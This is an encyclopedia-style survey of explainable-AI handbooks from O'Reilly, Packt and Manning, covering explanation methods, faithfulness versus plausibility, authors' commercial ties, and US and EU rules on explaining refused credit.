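# Practitioner handbooks on explainable AI from technical publishers

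## What it means to explain a prediction, and for what purpose

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning that explains a model's behaviour in terms a person can follow. Many models in commercial use are too complicated for anyone to read directly, and the people who build them, inspect them or live with their results want to know how those results arise. Since 2018, technical publishers such as O'Reilly, Manning and Packt have sold handbooks that teach XAI methods to working data scientists. These handbooks often use the example of a bank refusing a customer a loan because of a model's score, and someone asking why.

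### A refused loan

Packt's *Interpretation, Interpretability, and Explainability; and Why Does It All Matter?* describes how lenders used to work from fixed rules. An applicant's credit history determined a score, the bank's rules set the minimum score for a loan, and a loan officer could follow the rules or override them. Banks now train models on thousands of past mortgages, with dozens of variables. Such a *model* is a mathematical function fitted to past cases. The bank enters facts about a new applicant, such as income or the number of late payments, and the model returns a *prediction*, here the likelihood that the applicant will default. Each of these facts is a *feature*. If the predicted risk is above the bank's limit, the bank refuses the loan.

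How hard the refusal is to explain depends on the model. An analyst can trace the applicant's details through the branches of a short decision tree to the result. A tree of that size is an *interpretable model*, one simple or constrained enough for a person to read its workings directly. Hall and Gill (2019), in *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability*, note that such models are convenient in lending because, if the predicted risk moves in only one direction as a feature rises, the lender can easily say why it turned someone down. A neural network or a model that combines hundreds of trees cannot be read this way. Practitioners call such a model a black box, although its owner can inspect every number inside. Hall and Gill describe degrees of interpretability between the clearest model and the most opaque.

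For a black box, the lender needs a *post hoc explanation*, an account of the trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces afterwards. Packt's *Understanding the difference between interpretability and explainability* compares this to asking a person for the reasons behind a choice, except that "it's a human explaining the reasoning on behalf of the model". This difference matters because the explanation does not come from whoever or whatever made the decision.

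Post hoc explanations take several forms. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, illustrate two of them with the example of Mr Smith, whose bank refused him a loan. A *feature attribution* assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. In Mr Smith's case, it might show that his low income was relevant to the refusal. SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values from game theory, produces feature attributions. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to differ for the decision to change, for example that Mr Smith would have got the loan if his income had been 10,000 euros higher. A *surrogate model* is a simple model, often a decision tree, that the analyst trains to reproduce the complex model's predictions and then interprets in its place. Hall and Gill warn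 that there are few theoretical guarantees that a surrogate represents the complex model accurately, and they advise measuring how closely the two agree.

An explanation of Mr Smith's refusal is *local* because it covers a single prediction, while an explanation of how the model treats income across all applicants is *global*. Bordt and colleagues note that post hoc explanations are usually local because there is no general way to summarise everything a black box does. Hall and Gill add that a complicated function is often simple within a small region, so a local explanation can be more accurate than a global one. They recommend combining the two. Analysts can average many local attributions to rank features globally.

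Handbooks define *interpretability* and *explainability* differently. Packt treats explainability as the more demanding of the two because it extends to the model's inner workings and its training. O'Reilly's *Explainable Boosting Machines and Explaining XGBoost* instead treats interpretation as "a much higher bar than explanation". Munn and Pitman (2022), in *Explainable AI for Practitioners*, use explainability for techniques that start from predictions and need no understanding of how the model works. A reader who applies one handbook's definition to another will misread it. The distinction between reading a model directly and explaining it afterwards remains the same across these definitions.

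### One chart, two uses

Suppose the bank draws the attribution for a refused applicant as a bar chart, with one bar per feature. The applicant's most recent repayment status has the longest bar, and income has the second longest, which is much shorter. An employee matches the longest bars to short standard phrases, called reason codes, and tells the applicant that a recent late payment and a low income counted most.

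An engineer with the same chart might be concerned by the length of the first bar. Hall and Gill work through such a model, which predicts credit card default. Attributions over the whole dataset showed that it relied heavily on one feature, the customer's latest repayment status. The model usually missed on-time payments by customers who had recently paid late, and defaults by customers who had recently paid on time. A refused applicant could be told "Your last payment was late", which would be true and sound reasonable. To the engineer, the same reason is a symptom of a model that gives too little weight to everything else. The attributions identified the feature responsible, but establishing the fault also required an analysis of errors. Hall and Gill also recommend using reason codes to check whether a model gives high weight to gender, age, marital status or disability.

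The lender has a *communicative purpose*, which is to explain a model so that someone else can accept, check, contest or act on its decisions. The engineer has an *investigative purpose*, which is to explain a model to find out what it computes, including things nobody expected.

The communicative purpose covers several aims. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish justification, recourse and contestability. For a loan decision, justification concerns whether the lender should be using the model at all, which depends on the model's record over everyone it scores. Recourse concerns what the applicant could change to get a better answer next time. Contestability concerns whether the applicant has grounds to demand that the lender revoke the decision it has already made. An explanation can serve recourse without serving contestability.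 An applicant who learns that another 5,000 dollars of income would have secured the loan can plan to earn more, but cannot tell from this whether the lender had the right income on file. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactual explanations, such as this one, are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. Handbooks do not always distinguish these aims. *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, uses the word "recourse" for contesting a rejected loan application.

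Munn and Pitman's handbook for O'Reilly opens with two medical cases that show the investigative purpose more fully than lending does. In 2018 data scientists trained a model to detect disease in chest X-rays. It did very well in testing but terribly in hospitals, and for months nobody could find the reason. One researcher used an attribution method to colour the pixels that had influenced the predictions. The coloured pixels fell on what looked like faint scratches in a corner of the image. These were pen marks that radiologists had made to show where the disease was, and the model had learned to detect the marks instead of the disease. In the other case, eye doctors in Britain found that their model could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which no ophthalmologist had known to be possible. They needed to know whether this was a discovery or a mistake, and were persuaded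 it was a discovery when an attribution method highlighted the optic nerve and the blood vessels around it.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Plausibility* is how far an explanation agrees with what people expect or find convincing. *Faithfulness* is how far it matches what the model actually does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on separating the two because many researchers confused them. They give the example of a language system with an extra component that writes a justification for each output. The component is trained on justifications written by people, so its text sounds right but may not describe the computation behind the output. Plausibility is harmful when an explanation is unfaithful, and the danger is clearest in court. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful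 explanation, can mistake that explanation for the model's reasoning.

Human approval cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users cannot settle it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although none of the highlighting reflected how the model reached its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, such as a bank that wants its refusals to stand.

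Handbooks often advise judging explanations by their plausibility, though without using the word. Hall and Gill repeatedly write that a technique increases trust when the features it ranks highest fit domain knowledge and reasonable expectations. But an explanation that fits them may still be wrong about the model, and one that doesn't may accurately describe a bad model, as the coloured pixels on the X-rays did. The eye doctors trusted their result because the highlighted anatomy made sense, whereas the X-ray team built a new dataset without pen marks and trained again. The new model performed better in real use, which is much stronger evidence that the ink had been the problem.

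Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the model, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find some input where the two disagree. They therefore ask when a method is faithful enough to be useful. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Plausibility is not a substitute for faithfulness. In a controlled experiment with models that could take a shortcut, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that more plausible explanations did not imply less reliance on the shortcut.

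Plausibility is the natural standard for explanations used to communicate, and faithfulness for those used to investigate a model. A refused applicant needs an explanation that meets both standards, because a convincing but false reason leads the applicant to fix the wrong thing. The applicant sees only one decision and may never discover the mistake, whereas an engineer who acts on a false explanation has a fair chance of noticing because the model keeps making the same errors.

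### Explaining to question

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, base a criticism of the whole field on a similar division. They sort work on explanation into two cultures, named after the attacking and defending teams in computer security. BLUE XAI ("responsiBle, Legal, trUst, Ethics") is for people such as bank customers and patients, mostly once the model is in use, and its explanations should be simple. RED XAI ("Research, Explore, Debug") is for developers and researchers, mostly during training. They can handle complicated explanations, provided the explanations are faithful to the model and the data.

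Biecek and Samek complain that BLUE expectations hold back RED work. Journal and conference reviewers ask for user studies even of new methods meant for debugging, whose output no end user will see. Researchers grade a tumour detector's explanations by how much they overlap with the area an expert has outlined, although a mismatch may mean that the model has learned something odd, which an investigator would want to know. Biecek and Samek also argue that interpretable models need questioning too, because a model with as few as ten parameters is difficult to analyse and a transparent model can still be wrong or biased.

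Biecek and Samek call for more methods of examining models, both to extract knowledge from those that perform well and to find and fix faults in those that do not. They recommend that analysts compare several explanations, since each shows only one aspect of a model, and that the field develop benchmarks and common debugging tools. They also want researchers to compare models that perform equally well but behave differently, known as a Rashomon set after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same murder. Another of their recommendations is to use explanation in science, where it has already helped to discover a structural class of antibiotics. They call the attitude behind these proposals an explorer mindset, meaning a readiness to find relationships that nobody thought to look for.

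Biecek and Samek's evidence that BLUE dominates is thin, since they review well-cited survey papers from a single year and offer no systematic count. They also suggest that RED methods are less visible partly because companies may keep quiet about tools that improve their models. They respond more substantially to Rudin, the best-known critic of post hoc explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that designers should use interpretable models from the start, because explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice and could do great harm. Biecek and Samek reply that this criticism applies to BLUE explanations, which can make a model that does not work look as if it does, and that high-stakes models need RED questioning most of all. Their reply depends on the engineer's explanations being faithful, which the RED label does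 not guarantee.

### Where the purposes overlap

Biecek and Samek concede that many applications involve both cultures. They chose two because two are easy to remember, and they suggest "Purple XAI" for methods that developers and end users can share, especially SHAP. In *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar distinguishes between improving a model, justifying it and discovering insights. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), a set of interviews with practitioners and researchers, groups motives similarly. It places several people in two categories, including one who wanted both to debug a model and to understand its decisions.

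Auditors can be classified in two ways, because they receive a company's explanation and their job is to doubt it. Biecek and Samek count auditing as RED work, and *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025), which adopts their scheme, also assigns RED explanations to compliance officers and institutional auditors. Molnar lists auditors among the people to whom a company must justify its model.

Bordt and colleagues had already made a different distinction, based on whether the parties' interests align. In a cooperative context, such as debugging or scientific research, everyone involved wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial context, the parties want different things. A bank, for example, knows that a customer who is refused a loan may use its explanation against it, and post hoc methods are ambiguous enough that the bank can choose the version that suits it without anyone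 noticing. Explanations given to other people can occur in either context. A company that builds a skin cancer detector has to explain its predictions to doctors, but the context is cooperative because the doctors also want a tool that works.

The handbooks serve both purposes, but to different degrees. Hall and Gill say that understanding a model lets people learn from it and appeal against its mistakes, and suggest that appeal may matter more. Packt names trustworthy and ethical decisions as the main motive for interpretability, but also wants engineers to be able to debug a self-driving car and meteorologists to learn from a climate model. Munn and Pitman begin with the misled X-ray model and soon move on to LinkedIn, whose sales staff wanted to know the reasons for a model's scores. Molnar goes furthest towards investigation, suggesting that someone curious about how image-recognition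 networks work could study which concepts individual neurons react to.

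## The books, their authors and their readers

Between 2018 and 2023, O'Reilly, Packt and Manning published eight books on explainable AI, ranging from a report of about 50 pages to a volume of more than 600. Most of the authors are data scientists or engineers in industry, and they write for people in the same jobs. Several worked for companies that sell explanation software or advice on AI risk.

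### Eight handbooks

O'Reilly published the first edition of *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability* in April 2018 and the second in August 2019. Hall and Gill both worked at H2O.ai, which sells software that builds machine learning models automatically. Hall was senior director for data science products, and Gill was a senior data scientist and software engineer. They wrote the book for practitioners whose models have to satisfy internal validators, business partners and regulators. The second edition first explains the reasons for wanting interpretability. About half of its 54 pages then describe techniques, from visualising a dataset to debugging a finished model, and later pages cover the limitations of explanations and some ways of testing them.

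Rothman's *Hands-On Explainable AI (XAI) with Python*, which Packt published in July 2020, is closer to a course, with questions at the end of every chapter and answers at the back. Packt recommends it to data scientists and to project managers "who must face the contractual and legal obligations of AI Explainability" before a client accepts their application. Most of the twelve chapters centre on one tool or method. The first is about a general practitioner's program that diagnoses West Nile virus using a patient's Google location history and data on mosquitoes. The second applies the trolley problem, the puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several, to a self-driving car. A later chapter is about building a chatbot that gives explanations.

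Masís's *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python*, also from Packt, first came out in 2021. The 606-page second edition followed in October 2023. Masís, a data scientist with an interest in ethical AI, expects readers to have intermediate Python skills. The book begins with basic methods and goes on to causal inference, reducing bias and testing robustness. The account of lenders moving from fixed rules to trained models comes from the first chapter, though the worked example there is much simpler, a linear regression that predicts a person's weight from their height.

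Manning published Thampi's *Interpretable AI* in July 2022, for data scientists and engineers who already know Python and machine learning. In the preface on Manning's website, Thampi describes a doctorate on machine learning for wireless networks, followed by work installing AI systems for customers in manufacturing, retail and finance. A blog post about interpretable AI then drew far more responses from practitioners than Thampi had expected. Several of the book's nine chapters use an imaginary medical system called Diagnostics+ as a running example. Thampi starts with models that a person can read, then explains random forests and neural networks from the outside. Two chapters cover what networks represent internally, which is unusual among these books. The book ends with fairness and counterfactual explanations.

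Bhattacharya's *Applied Machine Learning Explainability Techniques* (2022), another Packt title, covers how to evaluate explanation methods in its first chapter, whereas Hall and Gill leave the testing of explanations almost to the end. Bhattacharya opens the first chapter, *Foundational Concepts of Explainability Techniques*, by asking how the adoption of AI can grow despite businesses' and consumers' concerns about opaque models.

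O'Reilly published Munn and Pitman's *Explainable AI for Practitioners* in October 2022. Both worked for Google, Munn as a research software engineer and Pitman as the leader of Google Cloud's Explainable AI team. O'Reilly grades the book as beginner to intermediate, although the blurb addresses experienced machine learning engineers. Munn and Pitman organise the main chapters by type of data, so engineers working with tables or images can go straight to the relevant methods. Later chapters cover evaluating explanations, presenting them to other people, and regulation. Munn and Pitman divide the people who receive explanations into practitioners, observers such as managers and regulators, and end users, who include domain experts and the people a decision affects. One person can have several roles. For example, a data scientist who has spent years on medical models may judge a prediction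 much as a doctor would.

Hall returned to the subject with two new co-authors in *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (Hall, Curtis and Pandey, 2023), which treats explanation as one part of risk management, alongside bias, privacy, security and the law. The 466-page book is for data scientists who want their systems to work better for organisations and the public. Chapter 2, *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, ends with the British "A-level scandal", in which a model decided school-leavers' grades and nobody was accountable for its decisions, even though it was well documented and understandable. Chapter 6 is a long exercise in credit underwriting. It starts with a penalised regression, a linear model fitted with a penalty on large weights, and moves to a generalised additive model, which can fit a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. It then uses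 an explainable boosting machine, a more flexible additive model that can also include interactions between features. O'Reilly presents the exercise as a series of documented trade-offs, since each step makes the model more complex.

The last of the eight, Dawe and Masood's *Responsible AI in the Enterprise* (2023), is mostly about governance. Packt recommends it to business stakeholders and AI ethicists as well as practitioners, and picks out four chapters for ethicists, auditors and compliance staff, including one on foundation models and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Apress has also published in this field, for example *Practical Explainable AI Using Python*, whose subtitle mentions Python libraries and frameworks.

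The material readers practise on varies a good deal among the five books with the most detailed published plans.

| Book | Example material | Software and model types |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and Gill | Taiwanese credit card customers | XGBoost, H2O |
| Rothman | Location history, US census records, film reviews, handwritten digits | SHAP, LIME, Alibi, Google's What-If Tool and Dialogflow |
| Thampi | Diabetes, breast cancer, school performance, adult incomes | PyTorch, LIME, SHAP |
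| Munn and Pitman | Tables, images and text | Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, Hugging Face |
| Hall and colleagues | Taiwanese credit data, chest X-rays | Explainable boosting machines, XGBoost |

XGBoost is a library for building models out of many decision trees. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near that prediction. The examples come mostly from medicine and personal finance, where the person affected by a prediction may want a reason for it.

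### Rival definitions

The authors disagree about what the terms in their titles mean. Masís would class a bank's attribution chart for a refused applicant as a form of interpretability. In the chapter on Packt's website, Masís defines interpretability as the extent to which people, including non-experts, can understand the cause and effect, and the input and output, of a model. An opaque model can qualify if someone can account for its predictions afterwards and its opacity does not make it untrustworthy.

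Explainability is the stricter standard for Masís, and it adds three kinds of transparency:

- Model transparency is the ability to explain step by step how the model is trained, for example how least squares finds the coefficients that minimise a regression's errors.
- Design transparency concerns the engineer's choices, such as using a 12-month season in a forecast because sales follow the calendar.
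- Algorithmic transparency covers automated optimisation, such as a systematic search for the best settings. Masís excludes procedures that cannot be reproduced because they involve chance.

The exclusion is severe because it rules out stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. No attribution chart could make a network trained this way fully explainable in Masís's sense. The criterion is also debatable, since an engineer who records the random seed can often repeat a training run. Masís wants total or nearly total transparency in fields such as clinical trials, consumer safety testing and accident investigation. At the other extreme, some systems do not even need to be interpretable. Examples are a model that occasionally misreads a postal code, because its mistakes have minor consequences, and an aircraft collision warning system, because it has had enough study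 and real-world validation to operate without human involvement.

Munn and Pitman would consider the bank's chart a standard case of explainability, since their looser definition covers much of what Masís calls interpretability. In their *Introduction*, they also define explainability by its audience, as the ability to describe a model's actions in terms that the users of its predictions can understand. A chart that an engineer understands might therefore not explain the refusal to the applicant.

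Hall, Curtis and Pandey take their definitions from psychology. In O'Reilly's extract from chapter 6, an explanation is a detailed, low-level mental representation meant to describe a complex process. An interpretation is a high-level, meaningful representation that uses background knowledge to put something in context. The bank's chart is an explanation. Interpretation begins when a loan officer looks at the long bar for late payments, remembers that the applicant changed banks that month, and sees what the bar probably means. Hall, Curtis and Pandey therefore believe that technical methods alone rarely achieve interpretation. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in a report on the psychology of the two terms. NIST adds that people differ in how much they prefer to base decisions on detailed explanations or on less precise interpretations, and concludes that systems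 should adapt their output to the user.

Hall's vocabulary changed between books. In 2019 Hall and Gill used "interpretable" as an umbrella term for anything presented in a way people can understand. Two pages later they called neural networks "uninterpretable", because "interpretable" had come to describe models that a person can read directly. They counted explainable boosting machines among those models and used "explainable machine learning" for methods applied after training. By 2023 Hall, Curtis and Pandey were calling the directly readable models "explainable models" and contrasting them with post hoc explanation.

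Hall and Gill also borrow a definition of a good explanation as one that leaves nobody able to keep asking why. Few attribution charts would meet this definition, because the applicant can always ask why a single late payment counts for so much. The answer lies in the training data or the bank's choice of model.

In the second edition of his Packt book, Masís warns that most practitioners make no distinction between the terms and that many academics reverse the book's definitions. This matters in practice for the project managers among Rothman's readers. If a contract calls for an "explainable" model, a supplier who follows Munn and Pitman could deliver a black box with an attribution tool. A client who had read Masís would also expect an explanation of how the model was trained, and one who had read Hall, Curtis and Pandey might expect a model simple enough to read. The contract would have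 to specify the questions the supplier must be able to answer.

### Sponsors and employers

Hall and Gill's report has the most visible sponsor. It opens with an advertisement for H2O Driverless AI that offers readers a 21-day free trial. H2O claims that the product's interpretable models, post hoc explanations and basic tests for discrimination let data scientists establish trust in their work and explain models to business partners and "potentially to regulators". A notice on the copyright page describes the report as part of a collaboration between O'Reilly and H2O. In the acknowledgments, Hall and Gill thank SriSatish Ambati of H2O for putting the company's resources behind their work, and other colleagues for turning the book's ideas into "enterprise software".

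The same notice links to a statement of editorial independence. O'Reilly says that sponsors do not approve content or editorial direction, though they may see a high-level summary to judge whether the material is relevant to them. Outside authors always work with an O'Reilly editor, and O'Reilly has the final say. These rules restrict what a sponsor can do to someone else's text, but they offer less protection when the sponsor's own employees write it, because those employees bring their employer's view of the problem. O'Reilly acknowledges in the statement that some of its outside writers are associated with sponsors.

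Parts of the report suit H2O. Hall and Gill promise at the start that readers can now have both accuracy and interpretability. They close by predicting that automated modelling systems, which H2O sells, will have to be understandable and trustworthy. Their example code uses H2O's library. But they also praise an Equifax credit model, use the independent XGBoost library, and spend several pages on problems that a salesperson would probably leave out. They warn that companies can use explanations to make a biased model look fair, and that equally accurate models trained on the same data can have different explanations. They insist that explanations alone do not create trust, which is more cautious than the advertisement.

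The sponsorship is a good reason to be wary of the report's enthusiasm for explanation tools, but it is not evidence that any particular statement is false. Showing that H2O influenced the content would require something like correspondence with the editor, or a systematic comparison with similar books by authors without such an employer.

Munn and Pitman are connected to Google Cloud through their jobs. The company was promoting explanation to its customers before their book came out. In *Why you need to explain machine learning models*, a post on its blog, Lakshmanan (2021) called explainable AI essential to the widespread adoption of AI and set out how Google Cloud could help. Google Research lists Munn and Pitman's book among its publications. Their division of users into three groups comes from their work with Google Cloud's clients. In the *Introduction* they write that many customers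 benefited from building explanation into their AI, but they give no figures.

Their business examples also rely heavily on companies' accounts of their own projects. For example, the consultancy PwC built a model to estimate the size of claims for a car insurer, and reported possible efficiency savings of 29%. This figure is weak evidence for the business value of explanations, because it is a projection that assumes the insurer would fully adopt models still at the trial stage, and it does not separate the value of the explanations from the value of the predictions.

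Munn and Pitman openly list unsolved problems with their methods, including how to demonstrate that an explanation is correct in practice and how to judge whether a technique is robust. They write that no solution has enough acceptance for them to recommend it, and they advise caution with explanations in high-risk or safety-critical systems. They are more generous towards explanation methods when they discuss research suggesting that the methods may be fundamentally broken. They prefer to read it as showing that the methods are open to attack, or fail outside the conditions they were designed for. That reading suits a company that offers these methods, though a researcher with no commercial interest could also hold it.

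By 2023 Hall had left H2O.ai to co-found BNH.AI, which advises large companies and start-ups on AI risk, and was doing research in support of NIST's AI risk management framework, according to O'Reilly's author profile, *Patrick Hall*. The preface to *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* has a section on the book's alignment with that framework. The book might bring BNH.AI new clients, or it might teach companies to manage AI risk without hiring the firm. According to the author notes in O'Reilly's Chinese edition, Pandey worked at H2O.ai, and Curtis, who had earlier advised financial firms, insurers, regulators and healthcare providers, worked at Solea Energy.

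The software used in a book is weaker evidence of its author's interests. Rothman uses several Google products, and Microsoft's Azure appears in one chapter title, but Packt's description of the book mentions no sponsor. Tools from large companies are often simply convenient for teaching.

If commercial work has influenced these books, it has probably done so through their choice of problems. Munn and Pitman recommend explanation methods partly because the same method works on many kinds of model. Their example is a demonstration by Accenture Labs, in which a lender could replace the model behind its home equity loans and still give applicants counterfactual explanations. This flexibility is more useful to a company that supports many clients with different models than to someone trying to find out how one particular network works.

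### Translations and new books since 2025

Much of what has appeared since 2025 is translations of older books. A German edition of Munn and Pitman's handbook, *Erklärbare KI für Praktiker*, was available from September 2024. O'Reilly added a Japanese edition, *実践者向けの説明可能なAI*, and a Chinese one, *可解释人工智能实践指南*, in May 2025. Both carry a notice that AI translated the text, with an address for readers' comments. They have 278 pages and the original has 276, so they are probably translations of the 2022 text with little or no revision. Munn and Pitman finished that text before the release of ChatGPT, so readers of the new editions get a guide to the models of that time. A machine translation also needs separate words for "interpretability" and "explainability", and English-language authors disagree about the distinction.

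Hall, Curtis and Pandey's book came out in French in November 2024 as *L'apprentissage automatique pour les applications à haut risque*. O'Reilly Japan published the Japanese version, *高リスク分野のための機械学習*, in September 2025 and credits five people besides the original authors.

Manning's new project, *AI Governance*, has a different subject. Bozdag and Bennati began releasing chapters in November 2025 through an early-access programme, in which customers read and comment on a book before it is finished. Bozdag leads AI security and privacy design at a technology company, and Bennati leads responsible AI and privacy engineering at a data company. Manning first expected to publish the book in summer 2026, then in the autumn. 4TU.Ethics, a Dutch academic network to which Bozdag belongs, announced in August 2026 that the two were still writing. One bookseller dates the paperback 24 November 2026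 but has no copies, while another is taking pre-orders for 30 March 2027.

The book is for engineering managers, security engineers and privacy officers who deploy generative AI. In a letter to early readers on Manning's website, Bozdag and Bennati describe a six-level governance cycle, from deciding what a system is for, through reviews and checks before launch, to monitoring it and learning from incidents. They also distinguish between companies that use AI through a web application, those that connect to a supplier's model and those that run their own, because each controls different safeguards. The risks they cover include leaked data, invented answers and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Manning's list of five skills that readers will learn does not include explaining a model's output.

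## What regulators require, and how the books present it

All eight handbooks came out before the end of 2023, and the law on explaining automated decisions has changed a good deal since. American regulators have withdrawn two circulars on complex credit models and replaced their guidance on how banks manage models. The EU's highest court has recognised a right to an explanation of automated decisions, while EU legislators have postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. American lenders' duty to tell applicants why they were refused credit is much older than the circulars and does not depend on them.

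### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application for credit must send the applicant an *adverse action notice*, which gives the main reasons or tells the applicant how to obtain them. This requirement comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, the federal rules that put the Act into effect. Existing customers have the same right if the lender closes their account or changes its terms for the worse, unless the change affects all or nearly all accounts of the same class.

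The reasons must be specific, must be the principal ones, and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, quoted this wording in a circular about lenders that use AI. The bureau explained that notices help to expose discrimination and let applicants improve their credit or get a lender's mistakes corrected. It cited a 1976 Senate report for the last two purposes. In Huang and Grote's terms, one short notice has to serve both recourse and contestability.

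A lender does not have to explain how a factor bears on creditworthiness. For instance, it must tell an applicant that a late payment counted against the application, but not why the model gives late payments so much weight. The CFPB concluded that lenders should be especially precise about the factor itself, since the applicant may not be able to guess how it relates to creditworthiness. Hall and Gill's ideal, an explanation that leaves nobody able to keep asking why, is far more demanding than this requirement.

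Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for denying credit and leave a space for others. A bank employee who matches the longest bars on an attribution chart to these standard phrases can go wrong, because a lender may not tick the nearest reason when the real one is not on the list. It has to change the form or write the reason in the space. A broadly correct reason can also be too vague. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks and similar institutions should write "insufficient bank references" rather than the form's "insufficient credit references".

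The CFPB applied the same reasoning to data that applicants might not expect a lender to use. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, the bureau wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes that profession matters because it affects income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, not just "purchasing history". In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission had already accused the card company CompuCredit of reducing credit limits partly because customers had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

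The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) imposes a separate duty on anyone who acts against a person wholly or partly because of a credit report, including employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it and the key factors that lowered it, in order of effect. The list is generally limited to four factors, with an exception for the number of enquiries about the person. A lender cannot use this list in place of the reasons that ECOA requires. A credit bureau's score may be only one input to the lender's own model, so the factors that lowered the score may not be the reasons the lender refused the loan.

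### What the withdrawn circulars changed

The CFPB issued two circulars on these notices. In announcing the first, in May 2022, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders had to give specific reasons even if they relied on complex algorithms, and could not use a failure to understand their own models as an excuse. The circular on sample forms, with the examples about professions and shopping, followed in September 2023. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to the *Withdrawn Guidance* list on its website.

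The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements on lenders. Withdrawing them removed the CFPB's interpretation but did not change ECOA or Regulation B. Much of the 2023 circular repeated Regulation B and its official commentary, including the rule against ticking the closest listed reason when it isn't the actual one, and the example about bank references. The examples about professions and shopping were the bureau's own and no longer have official standing. A lender that refuses a musician because of their profession and writes "insufficient projected income" no longer contradicts a current circular. But the notice must still accurately describe the factor the lender used, and a court could reach the CFPB's conclusion from that requirement alone.

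Lawyers for both companies and consumers expect the withdrawn documents to keep some influence. In *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the law firm Venable suggested that companies document how their policies follow the law itself rather than the withdrawn commentary. It also warned that state examiners, plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted the CFPB's positions. The National Consumer Law Center's library entry for the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) notes the withdrawal and refers readers to an article on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can also enforce federal consumer finance law, and parts of it allow private lawsuits.

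What counts as an accurate reason in a notice has therefore changed little. The risk of federal enforcement may have fallen, but a withdrawal is only indirect evidence of that.

### Guidance for banks and the NIST framework

Other documents cover what a bank should know about its own models. From 2011 the main one was SR 11-7, guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Model risk is the chance of losses or bad decisions because a model is wrong or a bank misuses it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017.

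All three agencies issued a replacement on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's letter to the banks it supervises lists SR 11-7 as superseded. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. Any handbook that refers readers to SR 11-7 is therefore citing guidance the agencies no longer use.

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, advises banks on testing and overseeing models and offers nothing to refused applicants. It is explicitly non-binding, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets.

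The agencies mention explanation once, in their advice on validation, which means checking whether a model works as expected. A validator should normally assess whether the model's design is sound. Evaluating the theory behind a model can be useful for some models, but for others the agencies think "interpretability measures", or a comparison with other models, may be more practical. They do not define these measures or recommend any. The validator's job is to find errors and limits that the developers missed. The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

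This advice is closer to Hall and Gill's use of attributions to find a fault in a credit card model than to anything in an adverse action notice. It also fits the credit underwriting exercise in the book by Hall, Curtis and Pandey. Banks that buy a model from outside are in a harder position because the seller may keep the code and data secret, but the agencies still expect these banks to understand the model's design and check its results.

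The guidance covers conventional machine learning, such as a boosted-tree model that scores loan applications. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as new and fast-changing. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

Hall, Curtis and Pandey align their book with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary. A company that follows the framework may still send an unlawful notice. The framework treats explainability and interpretability as two characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as safety, security and privacy. Aligning a book with it is a reasonable way to organise the work of managing risk, but does little to show whether an explanation would satisfy ECOA.

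### Europe's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, part of the preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

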